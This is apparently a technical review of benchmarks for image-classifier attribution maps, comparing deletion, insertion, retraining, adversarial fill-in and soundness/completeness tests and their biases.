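Picard and colleagues prove their noise result for noise added to the pixel, but the proof has a sign error. Adding noise between 0 and 1 raises the output by 0.5·w_i on average, so changing the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of the plain gradient's order, gives the lowest deletion score. Their wider conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on w_i·x_i for a zero fill-in and on w_i alone for noise.

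In a linear model, replacing the value x_i of pixel i with any constant r_i lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the pixel's weight. Integrated Gradients assigns the pixel this same amount if it uses r as its baseline. A test with a grey fill-in should therefore favour Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline, at least where the network is close to linear.

### Eleven fill-ins on a real network

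Nobody can derive the best order for a deep network, so Picard and colleagues ran experiments. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 and scored them on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 fill-ins included noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that keep only part of its frequency spectrum. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the fill-in, so a researcher could look for one that favours a particular method.

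Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of reliability. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by comparing the internal activations it produced with those of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas the deletion score came mostly from images close to it. The insertion test starts from a fully replaced image, so maps that return the network to familiar input in fewer steps score better. That could produce a stable ranking for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were slightly unstable as well.

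Picard and colleagues tested 10 fill-ins and 12 methods and found that the insertion score minus the deletion score still depends on the fill-in. Other researchers had proposed this difference as a remedy in 2024, after finding that it gave consistent rankings across the fill-ins they tried. Picard and colleagues suspect that the earlier study used only fill-ins that remove little information.

A good fill-in should remove the evidence and leave the network with an input it can process normally. If a fill-in removed all the evidence, the network would give every class about the same score on a fully replaced image. For most of the fill-ins that Picard and colleagues checked, the network instead confidently predicted some class. The fill-ins that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

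Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model doesn't avoid this trade-off. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test deletes it first, but the generative model fills gaps to match their surroundings and replaces the snow with more snow. When the test later deletes the dog, the model fills that gap with snow too, so the evidence for "husky" may even increase.

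Picard and colleagues propose searching for a separate fill-in image for each network, one that sets the inputs to the network's last layer to zero so that only that layer's constant terms determine the class scores. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and search only over the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, but removed information more efficiently than the standard fill-ins while staying closer to the training data.

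The measure of closeness partly favours these images because it uses the same internal activations that the search sets to zero. Even if a whole image produces no activation, a piece of it pasted into a photograph may not be neutral. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution. Their remedy is promising as a fill-in, but a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

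### Removing the pixels and retraining the network

A more direct way to deal with distribution shift is to train on the altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) as remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. It repeats this for larger shares of the image and for the other methods. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not supply. The network's unfamiliarity with grey patches can't explain the fall, because it was trained on images that contain them.

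ROAR solves this problem by instead measuring how much irreplaceable class information the marked pixels hold in the dataset. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object in *EvalAttAI* that it judges a map on a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. In the husky example, a faithful map marks the snow. Once the snow is gone, a new network can learn to recognise the dog, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. As with the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels, the result reflects the data and not what the original network used.

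Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, add that ROAR trains different networks for each attribution method, which makes the comparison between methods less fair. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, since comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires training fifty new networks.

Leaving the network as it is also has a drawback for users, which Hase, Xie and Bansal described in 2021. As Picard and colleagues summarise their argument, a network's response to inputs unlike its training data depends on its random starting weights and built-in tendencies, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect. Two networks might agree on every ordinary photograph but disagree about photographs that are half grey. A deletion test would then give the same map different scores on the two networks, although they behave identically on every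 image a user cares about.

### Training once on randomly deleted patches

Hesse and colleagues reduce both drawbacks by fine-tuning the original network once and using it to test every attribution method. They fine-tune it on ImageNet with one random patch deleted from half of the training images. The evaluation deletes exactly one patch at a time, so the network was trained on both kinds of image used in the test, intact images and images missing one patch.

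Each map is scored by dividing the image into 16 patches, deleting each in turn, and recording how much the class score falls. Spearman's rank correlation is then used to compare these drops with the total saliency in each patch. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. With four patches, rankings that differ only in the order of the middle two have a correlation of 0.8. The final score is the average correlation over all the test images.

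Fine-tuning changed how much a missing patch reduced the network's accuracy. For each image, Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal lowered accuracy most. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Network | Intact images | Worst patch deleted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.12% | 41.94% | 34.18 points |
| Fine-tuned | 76.92% | 53.97% | 22.95 points |

The fall shrank by about a third, so some of the original fall probably came from the hole looking unfamiliar to the network rather than from the loss of what it covered. The fine-tuned network may also have learned to rely more on other parts of the image, which would be a real change in its behaviour.

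Hesse and colleagues measured how far the fine-tuned network had departed from the original by comparing the probabilities the two assigned to the target class. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps of the fine-tuned and original networks were also much more alike than those of the ResNet-50 and the VGG-16. These results partly answer Nielsen and colleagues' objection, though a map could still be faithful to one network and slightly wrong about the other.

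The choice of fill-in mattered little in the test by Hesse and colleagues. Rankings with a zero fill-in correlated at 0.99 with those for random values and at 0.96 with those for blur. This looks very different from the instability Picard and colleagues found, but the two tests differed in several ways. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned a network for each fill-in and deleted only one patch at a time, and either step could have made the rankings steadier.

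Among 23 attribution methods, the best that works on any network was a version of Integrated Gradients that uses random images as baselines. It scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50. It beat the version with a zero baseline even though the test filled deleted patches with zero. The linear model would predict the opposite, so matching the baseline to the fill-in value does not always help in a deep network. BagNet-33, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches and so provides its own map, scored 0.797. It suits a test that deletes single patches because its patches contribute almost independently.

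The rankings with and without fine-tuning were similar, with a correlation of 0.89, but the order at the top differed. Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM did best without fine-tuning, and versions of Integrated Gradients did best after it. A reader who chose a method from the ranking without fine-tuning may have chosen it partly for how well it predicts the network's response to masked regions.

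This control limits the test's detail. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate them well, so the test is of little use for judging maps of scattered pixels. Because it deletes one patch at a time, a map also gets no credit for correctly marking two dogs when either one is enough for the prediction.

### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Removing pixels can add information about the class. If a map outlines a bird perfectly and the test paints that area grey, the image is left with a bird-shaped hole. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, so the map scores badly on ROAR even though it found the right pixels. If the test removes the background instead, the outline is just as visible, but high accuracy now improves the map's score. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, note that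 because of this kind of leakage, attribution methods can rank differently under the two orders of removal.

The amount of leakage is the mutual information between the class C and the mask M:

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

Here H(M) measures the uncertainty about the mask, and H(M | C) measures the uncertainty left once the class is known. If the mask is independent of the class, the two are equal and the leakage is zero. Suppose there are two equally likely classes and two mask shapes, one for each class, and the shape matches the class 90% of the time. The shape alone then carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class.

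L2X trains two networks together, and Jethani and colleagues found that they had developed a one-pixel code. ROAR does not train its new networks jointly with the attribution method, but they can still learn any regularities the method leaves in the masks. A fixed network has not been trained on the masks, so it cannot have learned these regularities, although a hole may still resemble an object it was trained to recognize.

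Hesse and colleagues avoid leakage by choosing the deleted patches without reference to the image or its label, so I(C; M) is zero by design. They point out that deleting along object edges would remove this guarantee. According to Hsieh and colleagues, F-Fidelity, a 2025 evaluation by other researchers, also fine-tunes on random masks that don't depend on the explanation. In both cases, the network learns to handle missing pixels without learning what a particular method's masks look like.

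The evaluator's own training can also affect a test in subtler ways. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) tested six systems that score how unusual the events in a video are. They described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and used a generative model to rebuild the system's input with parts of the graph missing. Removing the parts linked to outcomes changed all six systems' scores far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen parts, although the random removals altered the input about as much.

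When the generative model was also trained to make the targeted removals stand out, the score changes depended on the size of the alteration, not its content. A learned fill-in can thus create the difference that an evaluation is supposed to measure. The random-removal control detects effects of the amount removed, but it would not detect everything that a carefully placed hole might reveal, because random holes have different shapes.

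### A classifier that trains with its own masks

In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) build masking into the classifier. One network produces a mask, and a ResNet-18 classifies both the intact image and the masked one. Noise with the same mean and spread as the image fills the masked parts. The two networks train together, with penalties that push mask values towards 0 or 1, keep the mask smooth and make the internal representations of the two images agree.

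On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-18 was 70.22% accurate, while the new classifier was 69.76% accurate on intact images and 68.02% on masked ones. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy on masked images fell from 75.47% to 67.04%. Formby and colleagues then used the masks as saliency maps for the classifier's predictions on intact images and, for 500 ImageNet photographs, compared them with maps made with a sliding window.

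| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mask | 0.1601 | 0.5746 |
| Sliding window | 0.1866 | 0.5720 |

The insertion scores are almost equal. The deletion result is clearer, but the comparison favors the trained mask. The classifier learned to handle noise in places that its mask network selected, and the test for the trained mask puts noise in places ranked by the same network. The sliding window makes holes of other shapes, on which the classifier has had less training. Matching training to testing makes a comparison fair only if the training suits all the competing maps equally.

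Formby and colleagues conclude that the visible regions are sufficient for the masked prediction. This is necessarily true in a narrow sense, because the classifier receives only the masked image. But that image includes the outline of the mask, and the network that draws the outline receives the whole image and is trained to help the classifier. It could therefore learn to encode its own prediction of the class in the outline, as L2X did in its choice of features. The smoothness penalty prevents it from using isolated pixels for this, but not large shapes. Painting the visible region a single colour and then training a new classifier would show whether the outlines reveal the class. Carter and colleagues' experiment lacked this control.

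### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced ROAD in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). It replaces deleted pixels with noisy estimates, which are meant to make the deletion harder to detect. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev credit ROAD with showing that the shape of a deletion mask leaks class information. Because ROAD needs no retraining, it tests a saliency map on the same network that the map explains.

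Suppose a row of four pixels begins with 0.8 and ends with 0.2, and the test removes the two in between. Filling them with zeros gives 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2, which leaves a dark bar exactly where the pixels were removed. If each missing pixel must instead equal the average of its two neighbours, the row becomes 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, with no dark bar and no sharp edge for the network to react to.

But the better the neighbouring pixels predict the missing ones, the less information ROAD removes, which is why a random tenth of the pixels did so well in the SEAMS experiment. The shape of the map also matters. ROAD can repair a thousand scattered holes almost completely, but a single large hole of the same total area loses its interior detail. A test that removes the most relevant pixels first is therefore likely to favour compact maps over scattered ones, even if both mark equally important evidence.

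### Undoing an invisible attack

Some recent tests avoid visible holes altogether by using adversarial changes. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, start from a slightly attacked copy of the image and restore the original pixels in order of saliency. The attack shifts every value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that increases the network's error:

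δ = (1/255) · sign(∂L/∂x)

L is the network's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. A map gets a higher score, which is better, if restoring its top pixels quickly brings that probability back. The researchers leave out images on which the attack fails. They argue that this test hardly shifts the distribution, because the attack changes the overall range of colours about as much as raising the brightness by one step.

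They checked the test with two maps that ignore the network. A map of random pixel values should rank last, and a map of the edges in the photograph should rank second to last. The table shows how often this happened in 15 combinations of dataset and network.

| Test | Edge map second to last | Random map last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 |
| Insertion on black | 4 | 11 |
| Insertion on blur | 12 | 12 |
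| Undoing the attack | 15 | 15 |

This is strong evidence against the deletion test as people often run it. The random map even had a better average deletion score than Grad-CAM across all 15 combinations (0.302 against 0.310).

The attack-based test also ranked the methods most consistently from one combination to another. Its average Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.466, compared with 0.432 for insertion on blur and 0.236 for deletion. Its lead over insertion on blur is small compared with the variation between pairs of rankings, which had a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the attack-based test and 0.31 for insertion on blur.

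Nieradzik and colleagues also cite the smoothness of their curves as support. They wrongly infer that a falling curve must reflect a distribution shift, because they assume that restoring original pixels should never lower the class probability. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, restoring the cat may lower the probability of "dog" because the network has received real evidence for another class.

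### Who wins when the fill-in is an attack

The averages for some of the maps show a more serious difficulty.

| Map | Undoing the attack (higher is better) | Insertion on blur (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.441 | 0.708 | 0.427 |
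| Edge map | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random map | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best current method, with the plain gradient second. But the attack is itself computed from the gradient. In the two-pixel model, it moves each pixel by 1/255 against the sign of its weight. Restoring the first pixel recovers 4/255 of the output and restoring the second recovers 2/255, whatever their brightness. The best order is therefore to restore pixels from the largest gradient to the smallest. A deep network is not linear, but it may be nearly linear over a change of one brightness step.

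The fill-in again favours a particular kind of map. In a linear model, the gradient map would get the highest possible score on this test even for Fong and Vedaldi's blank sheet of paper. The test measures where a network is most sensitive to tiny changes, and passing the checks with random and edge maps shows that it measures this well. It doesn't measure whether a sensitive pixel also supplied the evidence for the prediction. The plain gradient had the lowest average score of the 14 attribution methods on insertion with blur.

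The test that Nielsen and colleagues propose in *EvalAttAI* has the same bias in a purer form. They scale down each saliency map, add it to the image and look for the map that lowers accuracy most. Adding a gradient to an image is a basic adversarial attack. They had expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method because it works directly on the trained model, and it performed best in their experiments.

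### Copying in values from an attacked image

Adversarial Information Masking, or AIM, uses a stronger attack and compares two orders of replacement. Hsieh and colleagues attack the whole input in ten steps and choose the strength so that the fully attacked version reduces the network to about chance accuracy. They then copy values from this version into the original, once starting with the most relevant features and once with the least relevant. A faithful map should produce a much larger fall in accuracy in the first case. Their main measure is the average gap between the two curves:

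gap = (1/K) Σ_k [A_least(k) − A_most(k)] / [A_intact − A_full]

A_least(k) and A_most(k) are the accuracies after step k of each order, and the denominator is the fall in accuracy when the test replaces everything.

Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM, zero fill-ins and an extended version of ROAD on nine datasets of images, sound recordings and EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp). They measured how well the two orders of replacement agreed on which attribution methods were best. AIM had the highest agreement in 30 of 48 configurations, the extended ROAD in 10 and zero fill-ins in 8. AIM's advantage came mostly from sound and EEG. On images, it led in five of nine configurations and the extended ROAD in four. Hsieh and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't prove a test unbiased, since both orders can share a bias.

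Their other check uses random maps, for which the gap should be close to zero. AIM generally came closer than the alternatives, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the top 10% and bottom 10% of a random ranking are both random samples of the features, so the expected gap is zero with any fill-in. Any gap that appears is due to chance, and the formula divides it by the total fall in accuracy. A chance difference of 1.4 percentage points gives a gap of 0.02 if full replacement lowers accuracy by 70 points, but 0.07 if it lowers it by only 20. Hsieh and colleagues set the strength of AIM's attack to make the total fall large, so part of AIM's advantage may come from this division. A fill-in that favours smooth maps over scattered ones could also pass the check easily, because a random map has no structure for it to favour.

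AIM and the test by Nieradzik and colleagues both rely on adversarial changes, but they rank attribution methods for images very differently. AIM ranked SmoothGrad-CAM++, a coarse class activation method, as the most faithful and the plain gradient last. In the other test, the plain gradient came second and SmoothGrad-CAM++ was among the weakest attribution methods. The datasets and networks overlap only in part, but that probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

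Nielsen and colleagues objected to an earlier adversarial test because an attack is designed for the whole image, and applying it only to selected pixels breaks up its pattern. This may help explain the result. A coarse map selects connected regions, which keep much of the pattern intact, whereas a gradient map selects scattered pixels. When pixels change by only one brightness step, the pattern may matter little, and the gradient still predicts the effect of each pixel. AIM's stronger attack could depend more on the combined effect of neighbouring pixels. If so, AIM favours compact maps for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

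Both tests also have the weakness that made deletion scores suspect. The values that AIM copies into an image were chosen to make the network wrong, so they can carry faulty evidence for other classes. When accuracy falls, the replaced features may have been important, or the attack may just have been effective there. The small size of the changes doesn't rule out the second explanation, since adversarial changes are small too.

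Hsieh and colleagues suggest further tests on synthetic data where the relevant features are known. Hesse and colleagues included one such dataset, FunnyBirds, in which researchers can remove individual parts of artificial birds. Of the Integrated Gradients versions they compared, the one with a black baseline did best on the artificial birds, while those with random baselines did best on photographs. Researchers therefore may not be able to use a test with known answers to choose a fill-in for real images.

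## Testing whether a method can also justify a wrong label

Another way to check an attribution method is to use it to explain a label the network rejected. Wagner and colleagues tested FGVis this way with the least likely class. Chefer and colleagues used arbitrary labels in the same kind of test, using Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient input subsets. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, built a general argument on this idea and turned it into a score.

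Gupta and colleagues treat a saliency map as a proof of a statement such as "the network labels this image a ship". The usual check is whether the network still predicts "ship" when all but the most salient pixels are replaced with grey. If the same procedure can also pick pixels from the same photograph that make the network predict "cat", the check can succeed for either label, so passing it is weak evidence of what the network used. They point out that this can happen because the positions of the grey pixels themselves carry a signal, a form of mask leakage.

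The argument is strongest when a procedure produces equally convincing maps for every label. If its maps for the accepted label are much more convincing than its maps for the others, we can still learn something from the difference.

### Completeness and soundness

Let f be the probability that the network gives to label a on the full image, and let g be the insertion score of the map that the method produces for that label, with grey as the fill-in value. The method is α-complete if g ≥ α·f, and β-sound if g ≤ f/β. Completeness requires strong support for labels the network accepts, and soundness rules out strong support for labels it rejects. The scores for one image and one label are

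- completeness = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f, 1 }
- soundness = min{ max(f, ε₂) / g, 1 }

The best value for both is 1. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with negligible probabilities. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest score over all labels, then average these scores over images.

In this test, the insertion score should match the network's own probability for the label. A map can therefore lose points if its score is above that probability, whereas in an ordinary insertion test a higher score is always better.

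For one ImageNet photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Gupta and colleagues compared three maps for each label. Two came from their own method, one with a stronger total variation penalty and one with a weaker one. The third came from a method that Phang, Park and Geras published in 2020, which trains a separate network to draw masks. In this example, ε₁ and ε₂ were zero.

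| Map | Insertion score for "desk" | Completeness for "desk" | Insertion score for "desktop computer" | Soundness for "desktop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Weaker penalty | 0.70 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.43 | 0.64 | about 0.075 | 1 |

The completeness figures for "desk" are 0.65/0.67 ≈ 0.97, 0.70/0.67, which the formula caps at 1, and 0.43/0.67 ≈ 0.64. For "desktop computer", the soundness of the map with the weaker penalty is 0.13/0.29 ≈ 0.44. With the stronger penalty, it is 0.13/0.15 ≈ 0.87, so the published 0.89 presumably comes from unrounded values. The map with the weaker penalty supports "desk" best, but it also more than doubles the support for "desktop computer", from 0.13 to 0.29.

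### A ship that becomes a cat

Two CIFAR-10 photographs give more extreme results. The network labelled one a ship and the other a bird, each with a probability of at least 0.99. It gave a probability of at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship photograph and to "frog" for the bird photograph. Gupta and colleagues then searched for masks supporting the right and wrong labels, always with a total variation penalty, which favours smooth masks. The insertion scores were about 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird", compared with about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", so the penalty had not prevented the search from finding support for the wrong labels.

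The soundness of these two masks depends heavily on ε₂. With the 0.001 that Gupta and colleagues give for their main experiments, soundness is 0.001/0.18 ≈ 0.006 for the cat and 0.001/0.71 ≈ 0.001 for the frog. With the 0.1 they used for their CIFAR-10 tables, it is 0.56 for the cat and 0.14 for the frog. Soundness scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same constants.

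The formula also leaves out a difference between the two cases. Someone who saw 0.94 for "ship" and 0.18 for "cat" would still know which label the network preferred, but this would be much less clear from 0.90 for "bird" and 0.71 for "frog".

### Filling the gaps from random images

The method that Gupta and colleagues propose searches for a small mask that keeps the probability of a chosen label high. It replaces the removed pixels with those of a random training image, so the network must recognise the label while parts of another picture compete with it. The search minimises

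−log f(e, a) + λ_TV·TV(M) + λ₁·‖M‖₁

averaged over random images, where e is the altered image, TV(M) is the total variation of the mask M and ‖M‖₁ is its size. Each search takes 2,000 steps with ten random images per step. By default, it adjusts a 56 by 56 mask and enlarges it fourfold.

Gupta and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As controls, the table includes a random map and a blob of saliency at the centre of every image, neither of which depends on the network.

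| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-image fill, default | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, full-resolution mask | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Same, weaker smoothness penalty | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, grey fill | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
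| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Central blob | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Completeness is high partly because the search maximises the same kind of probability that completeness measures. The soundness figure is more informative because the search doesn't directly optimise for soundness. For every wrong label, the search maximises the probability that must stay low for soundness to be high.

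Searching with a grey fill gave worse completeness, even though the test also fills with grey. If matching the search to the test simply gave an advantage, completeness would have been better. Perhaps the grey search found faint masks that stopped working once the test switched whole pixels on and off.

The central blob matched the default method's insertion score of 0.74, probably because Imagenette objects are usually in the middle of the image. When Gupta and colleagues cropped the images to random corners, the blob's soundness fell from 0.71 to 0.54, while their method stayed at 0.84. The random map had a better deletion score than their default method, and they conclude that deletion gives little information on these datasets.

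### Good soundness without trying

The method by Phang, Park and Geras scores 0.84 on soundness because it computes one mask without being told which label to explain, then returns that mask for every label. The score therefore does not reflect an ability to resist wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues call this cheating, though possibly unintentional. When they made their own method always return the mask for the correct label, its soundness rose a lot and its completeness did not fall.

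The softmax probably explains much of this. A mask that quickly reveals the ship raises the probability of "ship", which lowers the probability of "cat", whichever label the mask was meant to explain. A random map isn't designed to support any label, yet it scores only 0.69. Scattered pixels on grey are an unusual input, and the network may spread its probability over several labels until much more of the ship appears. If so, soundness partly measures how early a map reveals the predicted object.

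Gupta and colleagues also check whether a method searches hard enough for masks that support labels other than the network's prediction. They measure completeness only for those labels, on images where the second most likely label has a probability of at least 0.01. A method that returns the same mask for every label does badly on this. The check is necessary because their definition of soundness covers only the maps a method produces, so a method with a weak search can pass by failing to find a misleading mask that exists.

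### What the smoothness penalty achieves

Researchers had mostly defended smooth masks by saying that they look natural and avoid artefacts. Gupta and colleagues reject this defence because a pattern that looks like an artefact to a person may still affect the network's output. They argue instead that smoothness makes wrong labels harder to support. The table gives completeness, then soundness, for four penalty strengths, with ε₂ at 0.1.

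| Images and labels checked | No penalty | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top two labels | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.39 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, top two labels | 0.80 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.19 |

The lowest possible soundness score in the last row is 0.10, because an insertion score cannot exceed 1 and ε₂ is 0.1. A score of 0.10 therefore means that for practically every photograph, the search found at least one wrong label that it could support almost perfectly. A penalty of 0.01 barely changed this, and even the strongest penalty raised the average only to 0.19.

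Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as slight, which is fair for their default settings on Imagenette. The loss was considerable on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, where combining smoothness with a coarse mask lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71 while raising soundness from 0.19 to 0.75.

### Why smoothness helps a linear classifier

They also prove that smoothness helps in a simple case. A classifier answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The vectors w and x both have length 1, and no entry of either is larger than 10/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so a few inputs cannot dominate the result. The classifier is right on every example by a margin of at least γ, so y·(w·x) ≥ γ for the true label y. A mask keeps some inputs and sets the rest to zero. It supports a label if the sum of w_i·x_i over the kept inputs has that label's sign.

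With a free choice of inputs, one can usually support both labels by keeping the largest contributions in the desired direction. The theorem allows only an unbroken run of inputs, the one-dimensional version of a smooth mask, and assumes a random shuffle of the inputs beforehand. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ in each case:

- a run whose length is at least of order (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) supports the correct label
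- no run of a given length supports the wrong label, if that length is at least of order (1/γ²)·log(d/δ)

After the shuffle, each run is a random sample of the contributions, whose average favours the correct label. The chance that a run has the wrong sign shrinks exponentially with γ² times the run's length. There are also few runs to choose from, so if the runs are long enough, it is unlikely that any of them has the wrong sign.

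If the linear unit with 10,000 inputs equal to 1 has 8,000 weights of +0.01 and 2,000 of −0.01, its margin is 0.6 when scaled as the theorem requires. Someone who can choose any 500 inputs can pick only those with negative weights and get a sum of −5. But if the inputs are shuffled, a run of 500 consecutive inputs has an expected sum of +3 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so practically none of the 9,501 possible runs has a negative sum.

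The protection disappears when the decision is close. If the weights have random signs and sum to +1, the margin γ is only 0.01, and 1/γ² is 10,000, which is the length of the whole input. A run of 500 inputs would support the wrong label about 40% of the time.

The shuffle assumption fits images worst, because the evidence for a second label in a photograph may all lie in one place, where a smooth mask can easily select it.

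### Real evidence for a rejected label

Suppose a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, and the network's scores are 8 for "elephant", 4 for "zebra" and 0 for a third class. The probability of "zebra" is 0.02. If a mask hides the elephant and the "elephant" score drops to 0, the probability of "zebra" rises to 0.96, although the "zebra" score is still 4. If the saliency map for "zebra" has an insertion score of 0.5, its soundness is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. This value is too low, because the map correctly shows that the network can detect the zebra.

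Gupta and colleagues include photographs like this in an appendix. Their method marks the elephant and the zebra separately, while the method by Phang, Park and Geras returns one mask covering both. Gupta and colleagues present the separate masks as a benefit, since the network's output may give little sign that it has detected a second animal. They leave extending soundness to images with several labels as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the score can penalise these separate masks. The desk example may have the same problem. If there was a computer on the desk, some of the 0.29 was legitimate.

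*Less is More* uses maps for rejected labels to investigate mistakes. In images that a model misclassified, it looks for the regions responsible for the error and masks them to try to make the model predict the true label. A successful correction would count against soundness, because the model originally rejected the true label. The correction could still be misleading, because the mask can create faulty evidence for that label.

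A low soundness score therefore has two possible causes, which cannot be distinguished from the score alone. Testing the masked picture on a network that took no part in the search would help. Most good classifiers should recognise a real zebra, whereas a pattern tuned to one network should often fail on another. People could also look at the picture, but the aim is to judge maps without human opinion, and a person might miss evidence that the network uses.

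Showing what supports a label also differs from explaining why that label lost. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and argues that existing tests mostly neglect the second question. Soundness does not fill this gap, because it examines the map for each label separately. The paper also distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Dog?". A region that shows only that the animal is a dog could raise the probability of several breeds, and soundness would penalise that region even if the network relied on it.

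### What it costs to check every label

One mask takes 2,000 steps with ten altered images each, or 20,000 passes through the network. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet labels for one photograph would take 20 million passes. Gupta and colleagues note that only people who design or evaluate a method need to run this check, not those who later use it. To reduce the computation, they suggest checking just the most likely labels.

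Testing only the top two labels can miss many failures. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest penalty, soundness was 0.57 for the top two labels and 0.19 for all ten. The two experiments also averaged over different parts of the insertion curve, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, the label easiest to support with a misleading mask may not be the network's second choice.

A newer mask method can take less computation to test, but it still needs a lot. SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, also runs 2,000 steps per mask but uses only four altered copies of the photograph at each step. At one pass per copy, that makes 8,000 passes for one mask and 8 million for all 1,000 labels. The paper's listed aims are to test SEAMS for flexibility, faithfulness, use across architectures and use on medical images, and don't include testing it on rejected labels. No one appears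 to have published a repeat of Gupta and colleagues' full test on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Maps that pass but leave something out

If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the network to answer "dog", a map that marks only one can have perfect completeness, even though the network may have used both. It can also have good soundness if the maps for other labels give those labels little support.

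Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, define the same two words in a way that does detect this omission. For them, a map is sound if everything it marks is predictive for the model, and complete if it marks everything that is predictive. The map of one dog is then sound but incomplete. The scores are

- soundness = saliency on predictive features / total saliency
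- completeness = predictive information in the marked features / all predictive information

If a map has a total saliency of 10 and 8 of that falls on predictive pixels, its soundness is 0.8. Li and colleagues tested this measure on a linear model with 200 inputs, where they knew the right answer. Deleting parts of a correct map left its soundness at 1.

The two papers use "completeness" for almost opposite tests. Gupta and colleagues keep the marked pixels and test whether they are enough, while Li and colleagues remove the marked features and measure how far accuracy falls. A reader told that a method is "complete" needs to know which definition was used.

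Li and colleagues' version assumes that if a model performs better with one set of features than with another, the first set contains more predictive information. They rely on this assumption because nobody knows which features a deep network finds predictive. Faulty evidence can make the assumption false, because a mask that creates evidence can improve performance without adding information that the network had used. Li and colleagues fill the gaps from neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does, which should reduce the problem but can't rule it out.

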